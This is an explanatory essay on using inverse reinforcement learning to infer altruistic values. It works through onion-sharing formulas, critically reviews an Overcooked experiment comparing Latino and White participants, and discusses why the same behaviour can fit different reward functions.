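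Suppose a cook holds an onion. Keeping it is worth 3 to the cook and nothing to the neighbour, while sharing it is worth 3 to the neighbour and nothing to the cook. The reward is therefore 3 for keeping and 3w for sharing. Choice consistency, written β, is how reliably people take the option with the higher reward, and it multiplies the rewards before we take the exponential:

P(share) = exp(3βw) / (exp(3βw) + exp(3β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(3 − 3w)))

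With β at 0 the cook may as well toss a coin, and with a very high β the cook almost always takes the better option. Setting β to 1 gives the maximum-entropy formula. If p is the share of onions that people give away, we can then solve for w:

w = 1 − ln((1 − p) / p) / 3

In a community that shares 10% of the time, (1 − p) / p is 9. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.20, and subtracting a third of that from 1 gives a w of about 0.27. In a community that shares 20% of the time, the ratio is 4, its logarithm is about 1.39, and w is about 0.54. By this estimate, members of the first community value a neighbour's gain a little over a quarter as much as their own, and members of the second value it a little over half as much.

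A program can reach the same answer by going round the loop. The table follows it for the community that shares 20% of the time, starting from a guess that people put no weight at all on the neighbour's gain. In each round the program adds to w one and a half times the gap between observed and predicted sharing. (The gradient is three times the gap, because each unit of w adds 3 to the reward for sharing, and the program takes half a step at a time.)

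| Round | w | Predicted sharing | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.7% | 15.3 points |
| 2 | 0.23 | 9.0% | 11.0 points |
| 3 | 0.39 | 14.0% | 6.0 points |
| 4 | 0.48 | 17.6% | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 0.52 | 19.2% | 0.8 points |

The corrections get smaller as the prediction improves, and w settles at 0.54.

Even with w at 0, the model predicts that people will share 4.7% of the time, because it allows for mistakes. If people gave away only 1% of their onions, the formula would therefore give a negative w, about −0.53, which would mean that they were willing to accept a loss to make their neighbours worse off. More plausibly, they make fewer mistakes than the model assumes. The same behaviour gives a different w if we assume a different β.

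The estimate also depends on how much data there is. If the 10% comes from 100 independent decisions, its standard error is 3 percentage points, and w could easily be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.37. With 1,000 decisions, the range narrows to about 0.23 to 0.30. Those ranges assume that β is exactly right, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### When the value of helping depends on the circumstances

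A single weight is too simple to describe people who help only on some occasions. Suppose a cook cares about putting an onion on the hatch only if the neighbour has called for help. A weighted sum can give one value to an onion on the hatch and another to a call, but the onion then adds the same amount whether or not the neighbour called. The designers could add a feature for the combination, but only if they thought of it beforehand. The comparison of Ugandan and British infants suggests that the combinations that matter may vary from place to place.

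*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. The network takes a situation's features as input and outputs its reward, and its intermediate layers can represent combinations of features that nobody specified. The program still subtracts expected visits from observed visits, but it now passes the difference back through the network as an error signal, adjusting each weight according to how it affected the reward. The rest of the loop stays the same. The weighted sum is the special case of a network with a single layer. Oliveira and colleagues used this network for the cooking game.

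Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the network on simulated agents in two grid worlds, where 30% of the agents' actions were random. In one world, a square near an object of one colour was good if an object of another colour was also nearby, and bad otherwise. The network could represent this rule well, but the weighted sum could not. In the other world, every square was red or blue. A square was good if exactly four of the nine squares in its neighbourhood were blue, and bad if exactly five were. Although no single square matters much under this rule, the network recovered the rewards accurately and did better than the three methods they compared it with.

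The extra flexibility has drawbacks. In the world of coloured objects, the network needed more demonstrations than a rival method to do equally well, and it was slightly more likely to pick up patterns in irrelevant features. A program that fits a network is also no longer guaranteed to avoid settling on a mediocre answer. For altruism, a further drawback is that no single number in the network is the altruism weight, so researchers have to work out how altruistic the learned reward function is from the rewards it gives to particular situations.

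### Learning what serves a value, and how much it matters

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights readable by splitting the task in two. The program first learns what counts as serving each value, called the value's grounding. It then learns how a particular person weighs the values against each other, called that person's value system. In the kitchen, it would first learn how much each action helps the neighbour and how much it helps the cook, then estimate how much weight a given cook gives to each person's benefit. The ratio of the two weights would be the cook's w.

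Their example is a choice between two roads. The route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway. The driver takes the motorway because it is only slightly slower and much better for the environment. An observer who didn't know these scores might easily conclude that the driver cared more about sustainability.

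To learn the groundings, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons instead of observed choices. If people always choose option A over B and C, their choices don't reveal which of B and C serves the value better. So the program receives pairs of trajectories, each with a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one of them serves a given value:

y = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

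A y of 0.5 means the two trajectories serve the value equally well, and a one-point difference in their scores gives a y of about 0.73. For each value, a neural network learns a reward function that reproduces these numbers. The size of each difference matters, not only which trajectory is better, because it affects the sum when the program later adds the rewards for all the values together.

The program then keeps the groundings fixed and applies maximum-entropy IRL to a person's observed behaviour. It compares observed and expected visits as before, but adjusts only a short list of weights, one for each value.

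Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried this in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a high-rise building and has to balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). The program learned the groundings from 10,000 pairs of trajectories. The researchers then tested the learned groundings on new pairs, using various sets of weights, and the program picked the right trajectory at least 98.7% of the time. It then estimated the weights of six simulated firefighters, who ranged from caring only about professionalism to caring only about proximity. Every estimate was within about 0.002 of the true weight.

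Roadworld uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments, and has three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The groundings were easier to learn here because each value depended directly on one measured feature of the road. The program made no errors on the new pairs, and it reproduced the route choices of all ten simulated drivers exactly. But it got some of the weights wrong. One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the program estimated them at 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads in the simulation also save fuel, so a driver who cares only about speed and comfort takes the same routes as one who also cares a little about the environment. The learned weights still predicted this driver's preferences between random pairs of routes 95% of the time, the lowest score among the ten drivers.

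These tests gave the method favourable conditions. The simulated agents chose by adding up weighted values, as the program assumed. The researchers calculated the comparisons from the true scores, so they contained none of the errors that human judges would make. They also gave the program each agent's exact visit frequencies, computed from its policy, whereas an observer of real people would have to estimate them from a limited number of trajectories. The results are good evidence that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say they have not yet tried it on real data about sequences of decisions.

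Unlike plain IRL, the method also needs somebody to list the relevant values beforehand, not just features, and people to judge, for each value separately, how much better one trajectory is than another. In theory, if a value is a weighted sum of features, people need to compare only one more trajectory than there are features, provided the trajectories are well chosen. In practice, the researchers expect to need many more comparisons. Where exact judgements aren't available, they suggest asking people to rate trajectories on a scale and converting the ratings.

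Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that nobody gives a value a negative weight, so a person can at worst be indifferent to it. Their scheme therefore can't represent an agent that wants its neighbour to do badly, though the formula for sharing onions can, with a negative w.

The most demanding requirement is that everyone whose weights the program compares must agree on what serves each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that this may not hold in multicultural societies, which are where a program would need to tell one community's altruism from another's. For example, the Au and Gnau might judge that a large gift serves the receiver badly because it creates an obligation, while people in Pittsburgh might judge that it serves the receiver well. The program could learn a separate grounding for each community. But the weights on the other person's good would then apply to different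 things, so a weight of 0.5 in one community and 0.3 in another would not show which was more altruistic.

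## The Overcooked experiment with Latino and White participants

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues could check their estimates against the weights they had chosen for the simulated firefighters. Nobody knows the true weights for real people, so Oliveira and colleagues could only check whether IRL produced a more altruistic reward function for the group that had behaved more altruistically.

Between November 2021 and September 2022, the researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, meaning that they or their ancestors were born in Latin America. The researchers expected the Latino group to share more, partly because of the earlier work with infants and partly because other research had described Latinos in the United States as more collectivist (giving more weight to the group's harmony and welfare) and White Americans as more individualist.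 They did not measure collectivism in their own participants, so the experiment can show that the two groups behaved differently but not that collectivism was the reason.

An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), made broader claims. Its abstract calls a universal moral code for AI "difficult or even impossible" and proposes that an AI agent should acquire its community's "moral, ethical, and cultural codes". The published version calls a universal code only "challenging", and its title refers to "altruistic cultural values" instead of "human value systems". The narrower wording fits the evidence better because the game measures one kind of helping.

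### The game

The researchers simplified *Overcooked*, a commercial video game in which players cook meals against the clock. Two chefs work in separate kitchens. To earn 10 points, a chef puts three onions in a pot, fetches a bowl, fills it with soup and takes it to a delivery point. As in the earlier examples, the chef on the right has to walk much further for each onion than the chef on the left, who can pass onions through the hatch, a square called the "cooperation bridge". The chefs have separate scores, which stay on the screen along with the time left.

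Each participant played three rounds of 60 seconds. In Round 1 the participant was on the left, and a simple computer program (a bot) controlled the chef on the right. Whenever the bot passed the bridge empty-handed, it called for help and an exclamation mark appeared. In Round 2 the participant moved to the right. A random half of the participants had a neighbour that put onions on the bridge for them, and the other half had one that cooked only for itself. In Round 3 the participant returned to the left, and the bot called for help as before.

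According to the University of Washington (2025), the participants did not know that the other player was a bot. But the researchers did not measure whether participants believed they were playing with a person. People who take part in many online studies may suspect that a partner is a program, which would give them less reason to help. If one group was more suspicious than the other, that would look like a difference in altruism. The deception also means that the participants' behaviour does not clearly fit the definition of altruism as an act that benefits another. They gave up points for what most of them presumably took to be a person, but nobody benefited from the onions.

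Before the first round, participants had to show that they could move around the kitchen, take ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup. The researchers do not list passing an onion among these basic actions, so some people who shared nothing in Round 1 may have been slow to work out what the bridge was for.

### How much people shared

In Round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered (standard deviation 0.28), while White participants shared 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21). An analysis of variance, which compares the difference between groups with the spread within them, gave F = 11.81 and P < 0.001, meaning a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two populations shared equally.

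The published figures imply that the gap was about 0.41 standard deviations, conventionally between small and medium. The margin of error puts it between roughly 0.04 and 0.16 onions per soup, and group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation in how much people shared. Joseph writes that altruistic responses were "far more pronounced" among the Latino participants, which is too strong for a difference of this size. San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026), from the university of one of the co-authors, presents the study as a proof of concept and says the aim is not to categorise individuals or reinforce stereotypes, a caution that the 4% figure supports.

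The researchers set their sample size after measuring the difference between the groups in the first 100 participants. Those 100 are probably also among the final 300. If so, the significance test is slightly too favourable, because the researchers might have changed their plans if the early results had been disappointing. This is a minor concern because the P value is so low.

A bigger limitation is that the group difference was statistically significant only in Round 1. Participants were on the receiving side in Round 2, so Round 3 was the only other test of their generosity. Latino participants still tended to share more in Round 3, but the gap could have been due to chance. A real difference may still have existed, since half of the participants had just received help and half had not, which would have made their behaviour more varied and a group difference harder to detect. But a stable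 difference in values should persist from one round to the next, and a second significant result would have been useful evidence that it does.

Participants who had received onions in Round 2 shared much more in Round 3 than in Round 1 (F = 26.89, P < 0.0001), and the researchers describe their sharing as at least doubling. Those whose neighbour had kept everything shared about as much as before (F = 0.61, P = 0.44). Because the researchers assigned the bots at random, we can be fairly confident that being helped caused the increase.

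The reason is less clear. Participants may have been returning a favour, or copying a neighbour who had shown them how people behave in this game. Or they may simply have learned what the bridge was for, if the tutorials hadn't made that clear. Oliveira and colleagues compare the effect to how people adjust their behaviour to that of others, but the experiment's design can't separate these explanations.

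For comparison, Latino participants shared about 1.7 times as much as White participants in Round 1. So being helped for one minute changed people's sharing by at least as much as the two groups had differed. A program that learned from Round 3 would have observed half of the same people sharing considerably more, though their culture is very unlikely to have changed since Round 1.

### From recordings to reward functions

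The researchers avoided this problem by training their agents on Round 1 only. They cut each recording into short trajectories, which they call traces. A trace begins when the participant picks up an onion and ends when they put it in the pot or on the bridge. The researchers deleted every moment when the participant's chef stood still, so a player who hesitated before helping looks the same as one who went straight to the bridge.

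This produced 2,958 traces, about ten per participant. The researchers labelled 476 of them altruistic because the onion ended up on the bridge.

These counts seem inconsistent with the averages above. The other 2,482 onions went into the players' own pots, enough for at most 827 soups at three onions per soup. Players therefore gave away at least 0.58 onions per soup, more than twice the Latino average of 0.24 and about four times the White average of 0.14. Some players may have given away nearly all their onions and delivered no soup. They would have no ratio of onions to soups, and leaving them out would lower the averages. Alternatively, the published averages may be proportions of all the onions people carried. The altruistic traces are 16% of the total, close to the 18% that the two averages would imply for the whole sample. Oliveira and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy or give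 the number of altruistic traces for each group, which would help to resolve it.

The researchers sorted the traces into four datasets and learned a separate reward function from each: the Latino participants' traces, the White participants' traces, all the altruistic traces and all the non-altruistic ones. The last two datasets mix people from both groups and provide extreme cases for comparison. The "fully altruistic agent" learned from the 476 occasions when someone gave an onion away, so it may not resemble any actual participant.

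The reward function was a small neural network of the kind that Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced, with 200 units in its hidden layer. Its input was a list of 18 numbers describing the situation:

- the agent's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove (six numbers)
- the direction the agent is facing (four)
- the agent's place on the shortest path to the stove while it carries an onion (four)
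- whether the agent has an onion, whether the other chef has one, whether there is one on the bridge and whether there are onions in the pot (four)

The researchers chose these features by hand and left out some things the players could see. They did not include the call for help, so the network cannot learn whether one group helps more readily when asked. They also excluded the scores, so it cannot learn the kind of fairness that would lead a player to stop giving once the scores are level.

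The program also doesn't account for the time left in the round, so it can't distinguish gifts that involve a sacrifice from those that don't. A player with five seconds left probably can't finish another soup, and so gives up nothing by passing an onion. This could matter quite a lot in a 60-second round.

Oliveira and colleagues also write that they fine-tuned the features using "training results", without saying which results. Engineers normally adjust inputs to get a program to work, but if the researchers did so until the agents behaved as expected, the agents' agreement with the human data would be weaker evidence than it looks.

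Training followed the loop in the previous section, except that the researchers used proximal policy optimization to find the policy that each candidate reward function implied. This standard algorithm improves a policy by trial and error. The researchers judged each reward function by how closely the resulting agent's movements matched the participants', but did not report how close the match was.

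### The Sharing Ratio

To compare how altruistic the four reward functions were, the researchers took trajectories from the human recordings in which people shared an onion and others in which people cooked with it, and calculated how rewarding each kind was under a given reward function:

Sharing Ratio = average reward of the sharing trajectory / average reward of the cooking trajectory

The average reward of a trajectory τ with n steps is:

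ART(τ) = [norm(r₁) + norm(r₂) + … + norm(rₙ)] / n

Here r₁ is the learned reward at the first step, r₂ at the second, and so on. "Norm" means min-max normalisation, which rescales the rewards so the lowest possible value becomes 0 and the highest 1.

In an invented example, a walk to the bridge takes four steps, with normalised rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, which average 0.45. A walk to the pot takes five steps, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.5. The Sharing Ratio is 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9. A more altruistic reward function would give a higher reward for the last step to the bridge, which would raise the ratio.

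An agent that never shares still has a ratio above 0, because the two walks have a lot in common. On both, the agent starts near the onion store and carries an onion, and even a completely selfish reward function gives some reward for carrying onions, since soup is made from them. Similarly, the fully altruistic agent gets some reward on the way to the pot. A ratio of 1 means that the two walks are equally rewarding on average, and a reward function that favours sharing strongly enough could give a higher ratio. We can therefore use the ratio to rank agents, but a ratio of 0.9 does not mean that an agent values its neighbour's gain at 90% of its own.

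The fully altruistic agent had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the non-altruistic agent. The Latino-trained agent also had a higher ratio than the White-trained agent in all six rearranged kitchens.

We should expect this order if the training worked. The Latino and White datasets both mix altruistic and non-altruistic traces, so agents trained on them should fall between the two extremes, with the agent trained on more sharing closer to the altruistic end. The result is a useful check that the procedure can detect a modest difference between two noisy sets of recordings. But any two sets of players who shared at different rates should have produced a similar result, whatever the reason for the difference.

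The ratio also measures rewards rather than behaviour. The University of Washington reports that the Latino-trained agent gave away more onions when it played the game, but the paper does not give the number for either agent. Those numbers would have been easier to compare with what the participants did. The paper's supplement shows one trajectory for each agent, in which the Latino-trained agent shares an onion and the White-trained agent cooks with its onion.

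### The learned values

The researchers also examined what the learned rewards gave to particular features. Both groups' reward functions put a high value on onions in the pot, as they should, since making soup is the object of the game. The Latino-trained function put a higher value than the White-trained one on an onion on the bridge, and also on the other chef holding an onion. The researchers later used the last of these in a task about donating money, where they renamed it "other agent has the resource":

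| Agent | Other agent has the resource | I have the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | 1 |
| White-trained | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino-trained | 0.27 | 1 |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 1 |

The values of 0.27 for the Latino participants and 0.08 for the White participants are positions on a scale between two extreme agents, whose values are exactly 0 and 1. They don't show that the Latino participants cared more than three times as much about their neighbours. By the formula in the previous section, people who always shared would have an infinitely high w and people who never shared an infinitely low one, so the ends of the scale can't be altruism weights in that sense. If the researchers had fixed the lower end somewhere else, the ratio between the two groups' values would change, though their order would stay the same. The two groups' own behaviour differed by a factor of only about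 1.7.

It is also unclear where the 0.27 comes from. Each trace ends when the onion reaches the bridge, so the traces never show the other chef holding the gift. If the other chef is holding an onion during a trace, the bot either fetched it for itself or received it as an earlier gift. The reward for the other chef holding an onion may therefore depend partly on timing, such as where the bot happened to be when generous players were walking to the bridge. The value of an onion on the bridge is more directly connected with giving, because the altruistic traces end with the onion there, but the researchers carried the 0.27 over to the donation task instead.

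### Women, men and the missing reweighting

Women made up 77.9% of the White sample and 51.8% of the Latino sample, and men shared more than women in Round 1. Oliveira and colleagues report in their supplement that this gender difference was about 10%, twice the difference between the cultural groups. Part of the apparent cultural difference could therefore be due to the different proportions of men in the two samples.

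We can estimate roughly how large a part. Men made up 48.2% of the Latino sample and 22.1% of the White sample, a difference of 26.1 percentage points. If men in both groups share g more onions per soup than women, the imbalance alone produces a gap between the groups of:

0.261 × g

The supplement does not make clear what g is. If men shared 0.10 more onions per soup, the imbalance would produce a gap of about 0.026, or a quarter of the observed 0.10 gap between the groups. If they shared 0.20 more, twice the observed gap, it would produce about 0.052, or half.

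Even the higher figure leaves a gap to explain. Oliveira and colleagues found that Latino participants still shared significantly more after controlling for age, gender and political orientation. This is decent evidence that gender doesn't fully explain the difference, but they don't report how large the difference was after these controls. The controls they list also don't include education, video game experience or which of the three recruitment platforms participants came from. Gaming experience could matter if experienced players worked out the bridge sooner. It might also be why men shared more, though the study has no evidence on that.

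The controls apply only to the analysis of the human data. The agents learned from the traces, and Oliveira and colleagues do not describe balancing these for gender. So the White-trained agent learned from a group that was nearly four-fifths women, and the Latino-trained agent from one that was about half women. The difference between the learned values, 0.08 and 0.27, may be partly a difference between women and men.

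The obvious remedy is to reweight the White sample to match the gender balance of the Latino sample. Each trace from a White woman would count as about 0.66 of a trace, and each trace from a White man as about 2.2. But there were only 42 White men, so a few unusual players among them could change the result a lot. The researchers could also have trained agents on women alone, using 57 Latino and 148 White participants. If the values these two agents learned were still far apart, gender could not explain the difference.

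A still simpler test would be to train one agent on all the men and another on all the women. Because the gender difference was larger than the ethnic one, the male-trained agent would probably have been more altruistic, perhaps by a wider margin than that between the Latino-trained and White-trained agents. Few people would conclude that the program had learned the values of male culture. They would ask what else differed between the men and women who signed up, and the same question applies to the Latino and White participants.

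### How much the learned values might vary

Oliveira and colleagues report one learned value for each group, with no margin of error. Two sources of chance could have affected these values. The first is the training. Neural networks usually start from random weights, and proximal policy optimization explores at random, so two runs on identical data can end with different reward functions. The paper doesn't report how many times the researchers trained each agent or how much the results varied. The only error bars it describes are for the donation task, and they show how much an agent's giving varied over 100 episodes. Those episodes differ in the agents' expenses and income but use the same learned rewards, so the error bars don't show how much the rewards would change if the researchers trained the agent again.

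The second is the choice of participants. The 2,958 traces come from only 300 people, and one person's ten traces are likely to be similar, so the full set contains much less information than 2,958 independent decisions would. A different group of 110 Latino participants might have produced a value well above or below 0.27.

Researchers can measure both kinds of variation by training each agent many times, from different random starting points and on samples redrawn from the participants. They could also split the White participants at random into two halves, with no cultural difference between them, and train an agent on each. If the two agents' learned values were often as far apart as 0.08 and 0.27, the reported gap would be little evidence of a cultural difference. Oliveira and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers could run these tests.

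The results from the rearranged kitchens and the donation task don't remove this uncertainty, because the researchers reused the rewards learned from Round 1. If chance made the Latino-trained rewards more altruistic, the agent would have looked more generous in all the later tests too.

Rajesh Rao, the senior author, told the University of Washington that he thinks the method would scale as developers supply more varied data from each culture. The study did not vary the amount of data, so this is an untested prediction. More participants would reduce sampling error, but they would not correct a gender imbalance in recruitment or let the program learn about calls for help if its features omit those calls.

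### Helping without losing money

Participants recruited through Prolific, the largest of the three platforms, received a flat US$2 for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered. Helping therefore lowered their score slightly but didn't affect their pay. An average player carried about ten onions in the minute, and each onion is a third of a 10-point soup, so a player gave up roughly 3 points by taking one to the bridge instead of the pot.

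Passing an onion was a bigger sacrifice for players who cared more about their score. Someone who signed up for the $2 and didn't mind losing gave up almost nothing. If more people in one group were indifferent to their scores, that group would share more without caring any more about the neighbour. The values that the researchers carried over to the donation task could not reflect this, because they give every agent the same value of 1 for having the resource. Any difference in how much the groups cared about their own points would therefore appear as a difference in how much they cared about the other player.

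Oliveira and colleagues concede that the lack of a financial incentive may have widened the difference between the groups, and they suggest paying people for each soup. The difference could shrink if the Latino participants had been generous mainly because they lost little by helping, or grow if the White participants helped even less once money was involved. The infant experiments are a reason to expect some change, since fewer infants gave fruit away just before a meal. With even a few cents per soup, what players lost by helping would depend less on how much they wanted to win.

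## Why the same behaviour can fit different values

The recordings would still have fitted more than one account of what the players valued even if Oliveira and colleagues had paid the players for every soup and balanced the two groups for gender. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this problem when they introduced inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They worked out which reward functions make a given policy the best one, and found a great many.

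A reward function is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data. Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which action is best. Ambiguity matters when two reward functions fit the same behaviour but imply different levels of altruism, or would lead an agent to act differently in other situations.

### One sharing rate, several explanations

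In the earlier example, an onion was worth 3 and β (choice consistency) was 1. The estimated altruism weight, w, was about 0.27 for the community that shared 10% of the time and 0.54 for the one that shared 20%. If β is 2 instead, the same sharing rates give about 0.63 and 0.77. The 20% community still looks more altruistic, but the gap is half as large.

Even the ranking assumes that β is the same in both places. If β is 1 in the 10% community and 0.63 in the 20% community, then w is 0.27 in both. Keeping the onion is the better option for people with that weight, so sharing is a mistake, and people who choose less carefully make it more often. Carelessness could even explain all of the sharing, since two communities of completely selfish people would also share 10% and 20% of the time if their β values were 0.73 and 0.46.

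People's beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose β is 1 and w is 0.27 in both communities, but members of the 20% community believe that the neighbour gains 6 from an onion instead of 3. That belief alone would raise their sharing to 20%. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats this as a general problem, since an agent's behaviour only partly reveals how it thinks the world works and what it wants.

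All these explanations fit because of the form of the equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (w × G − C)

Here p is the share of onions that people give away, G is what they think the neighbour gains and C is what they think they give up. We can estimate p from the recordings, but the four quantities on the right are unknown. Recording more choices of the same kind makes the estimate of p more precise but doesn't help to separate the unknowns.

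Longer tasks have a further ambiguity. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL together with a branch of economics that developed much the same methods. With ten situations and five actions, a policy consists of 40 independent numbers, but by their formula, the rewards, beliefs and patience that might explain it involve 541 unknowns.

They also explain how to change a reward function without changing behaviour. Suppose we add 5 to the reward for stepping up to the hatch and subtract 5 from the reward for stepping away. If every round ends with the cook away from the hatch, the adjustments cancel out and she behaves exactly as before (ignoring any preference for getting rewards sooner). But someone who read the new rewards would think she loved being at the hatch. The adjustments also stop cancelling out if the kitchen changes. With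 a crate in front of the hatch, an agent that had learned these rewards could collect 5 points each time it walked into the crate, without ever losing 5 for stepping away.

Adding a second player doesn't necessarily make a player's values easier to identify. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that observing one fixed pair of policies can leave a player's reward function unidentifiable, even if we only want to predict that player's best responses. In Round 1 of the cooking game, every participant faced the same bot in the same kitchen, so a player who would help anyone could have behaved identically to one who would help only someone at a disadvantage.

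### Why simplicity does not settle it

So far the cooks have been careless or misinformed in ways that fit a formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how rational people are, or in what ways they go wrong. We might hope that the simplest explanation would be roughly right, for example that a cook likes to help but sometimes forgets. Their argument against this goes as follows:

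1. Behaviour depends on a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward function into a policy, with all its biases and errors. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour.
2. Any reward function can fit any policy if we pair it with the right planner. In the extreme case, the planner ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy regardless.
3. The observer therefore needs some way to choose between pairs, and could choose the simplest, meaning the pair that the shortest computer program can generate.
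4. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
5. Some absurd pairs contain almost nothing else. In one, the cook wants nothing and acts by reflex. In another, she wants to make exactly the moves she makes. In a third, she hates all of those moves and always does what she hates most.
6. Reversing both parts of any pair gives another that fits equally well and is about equally simple. A cook who wants her neighbour to do well and plans sensibly becomes one who wants her neighbour to do badly and always plans to defeat her own aim.
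7. A sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how serious they are.

If all this is right, a preference for simplicity will favour the absurd pairs, and it cannot separate a sensible pair from its reverse.

The claim that sensible pairs are more complex is only a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. They support it by pointing out how much detail an account of human irrationality needs. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. A 1984 comparison found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. This matters for learning a community's altruism because an outsider may see a lapse where a member would see a deliberate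 choice. But even if the conjecture is wrong and sensible pairs are as simple as the absurd ones, simplicity still wouldn't rule out the cook who wants her neighbour to fail.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less outlandish example of one action that could serve opposite aims. Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet Alice acts sensibly in both cases.

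People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone. This seems right, but an assumption that doesn't come from the data can still be a good one. Few of us seriously worry, for example, that our neighbours are trying to harm us and failing. The formula for w excludes such neighbours from the start by assuming that people take better options more often than worse ones, so its estimate is only as good as that assumption.

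### Added assumptions, varied environments and questions

Economists often assume a value for the reward of one action in each situation. In a study of serialised fiction described by Rawat and Rust, the researchers set the reward for stopping reading to zero and estimated the other rewards relative to that. In the kitchen, we might assign zero to standing still. But if it feels rude to stand still while the neighbour is calling for help, the true reward is negative. The other estimates would then be wrong too, even though the model would fit the behaviour perfectly.

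If we know what people want, we can infer their beliefs from their behaviour. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game when they serve, so researchers have estimated how likely players think they are to win with each direction of serve. We can't do the same for altruism, because we don't know what people want.

Adding assumptions can work. Rawat and Rust cite models that researchers fitted to the control group of a field experiment, which then accurately predicted how the treatment group behaved. But a good fit to the original data is poor evidence that the assumptions are right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people don't choose in the way the model assumes, the method still produces a well-defined reward function, but it may not be theirs.

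The assumption can fail when people are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers learners whose choices, averaged over time, become as good as the best they could have made. In general, their behaviour reveals which action they prefer in each situation but not how strongly they prefer it, and estimating altruism depends on that strength. The usual formula reveals more only because it assumes that people know exactly what each option is worth to them, which is a strong assumption about someone in the first minute of an unfamiliar cooking game.

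A second remedy is to observe people in several environments. Suppose an observer doubles the neighbour's gain from 3 to 6, and the cooks know about it. Three explanations of the 10% sharing rate then lead to very different predictions:

| Explanation | β | w | Sharing when the neighbour gains 3 | Sharing when the neighbour gains 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and careless | 0.73 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
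| Slightly altruistic | 1 | 0.27 | 10% | 20% |
| More altruistic and more consistent | 2 | 0.63 | 10% | 83% |

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a much more general result. If people choose according to the maximum-entropy formula, we can recover their reward function by observing them in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience. Rawat and Rust add that this determines the rewards only up to a constant.

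This is a strong reply to the problem Ng and Russell raised, but not to the one Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because it depends on knowing how people choose. It also doesn't help with every false belief. Suppose cooks with a w of 0.27 always think the neighbour's gain is twice its real size. They will behave like well-informed cooks with a w of 0.54 however much we vary the real gain, because the error has the same effect as doubling w in every environment.

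*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for people who misperceive the outcomes they learn from. In an invented example, passing an onion works out well 50% of the time and keeping it 40%, but the cook notices only 60% of her successes. To her, the rates seem to be 30% and 24%. She will behave just like a cook who notices every success in a kitchen where those are the real rates. An observer who sees only actions can only guess which of the two cooks it is watching, however long it watches. This is a worst case, because an observer who could also count the real successes would know which kitchen it was.

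Their remedy is for the observer to intervene, making a person's chosen action fail several times in a row and checking whether they continue with it. An unbiased person gives up, while someone with strong confirmation bias carries on, because they discount failures when confident of success. Biechy and colleagues prove that a limited number of failures is enough to distinguish the two, provided the person was confident enough to begin with. But the test can't distinguish the cook who misses 40% of her successes from an attentive cook, because both see only failures. It's also a rather unpleasant way to study altruism, because the observer has to make people's attempts to help fail.

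Asking questions is easier. If we ask cooks how much they think the neighbour gains from an onion, we can distinguish a high w from an exaggerated belief about that gain. Asking why they helped is less reliable, because some blood donors claim selfish motives to seem normal.

### Other reasons to pass an onion

Besides mistakes and false beliefs, a program could confuse the expectation of returned favours with concern for the neighbour. With β at 1, the 20% community behaves as though passing an onion gave the cook a reward of about 1.61. The estimate of 0.54 for w assumes that all of this comes from concern for the neighbour, who gains 3. If the cooks also expect favours in return worth 1 per onion, concern for the neighbour accounts for only 0.61, and w falls to about 0.20.

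In the cooking game, participants who had just received help shared much more, so sharing could well depend on what people expect from each other. The obvious test is to see whether people help strangers they will never meet again.

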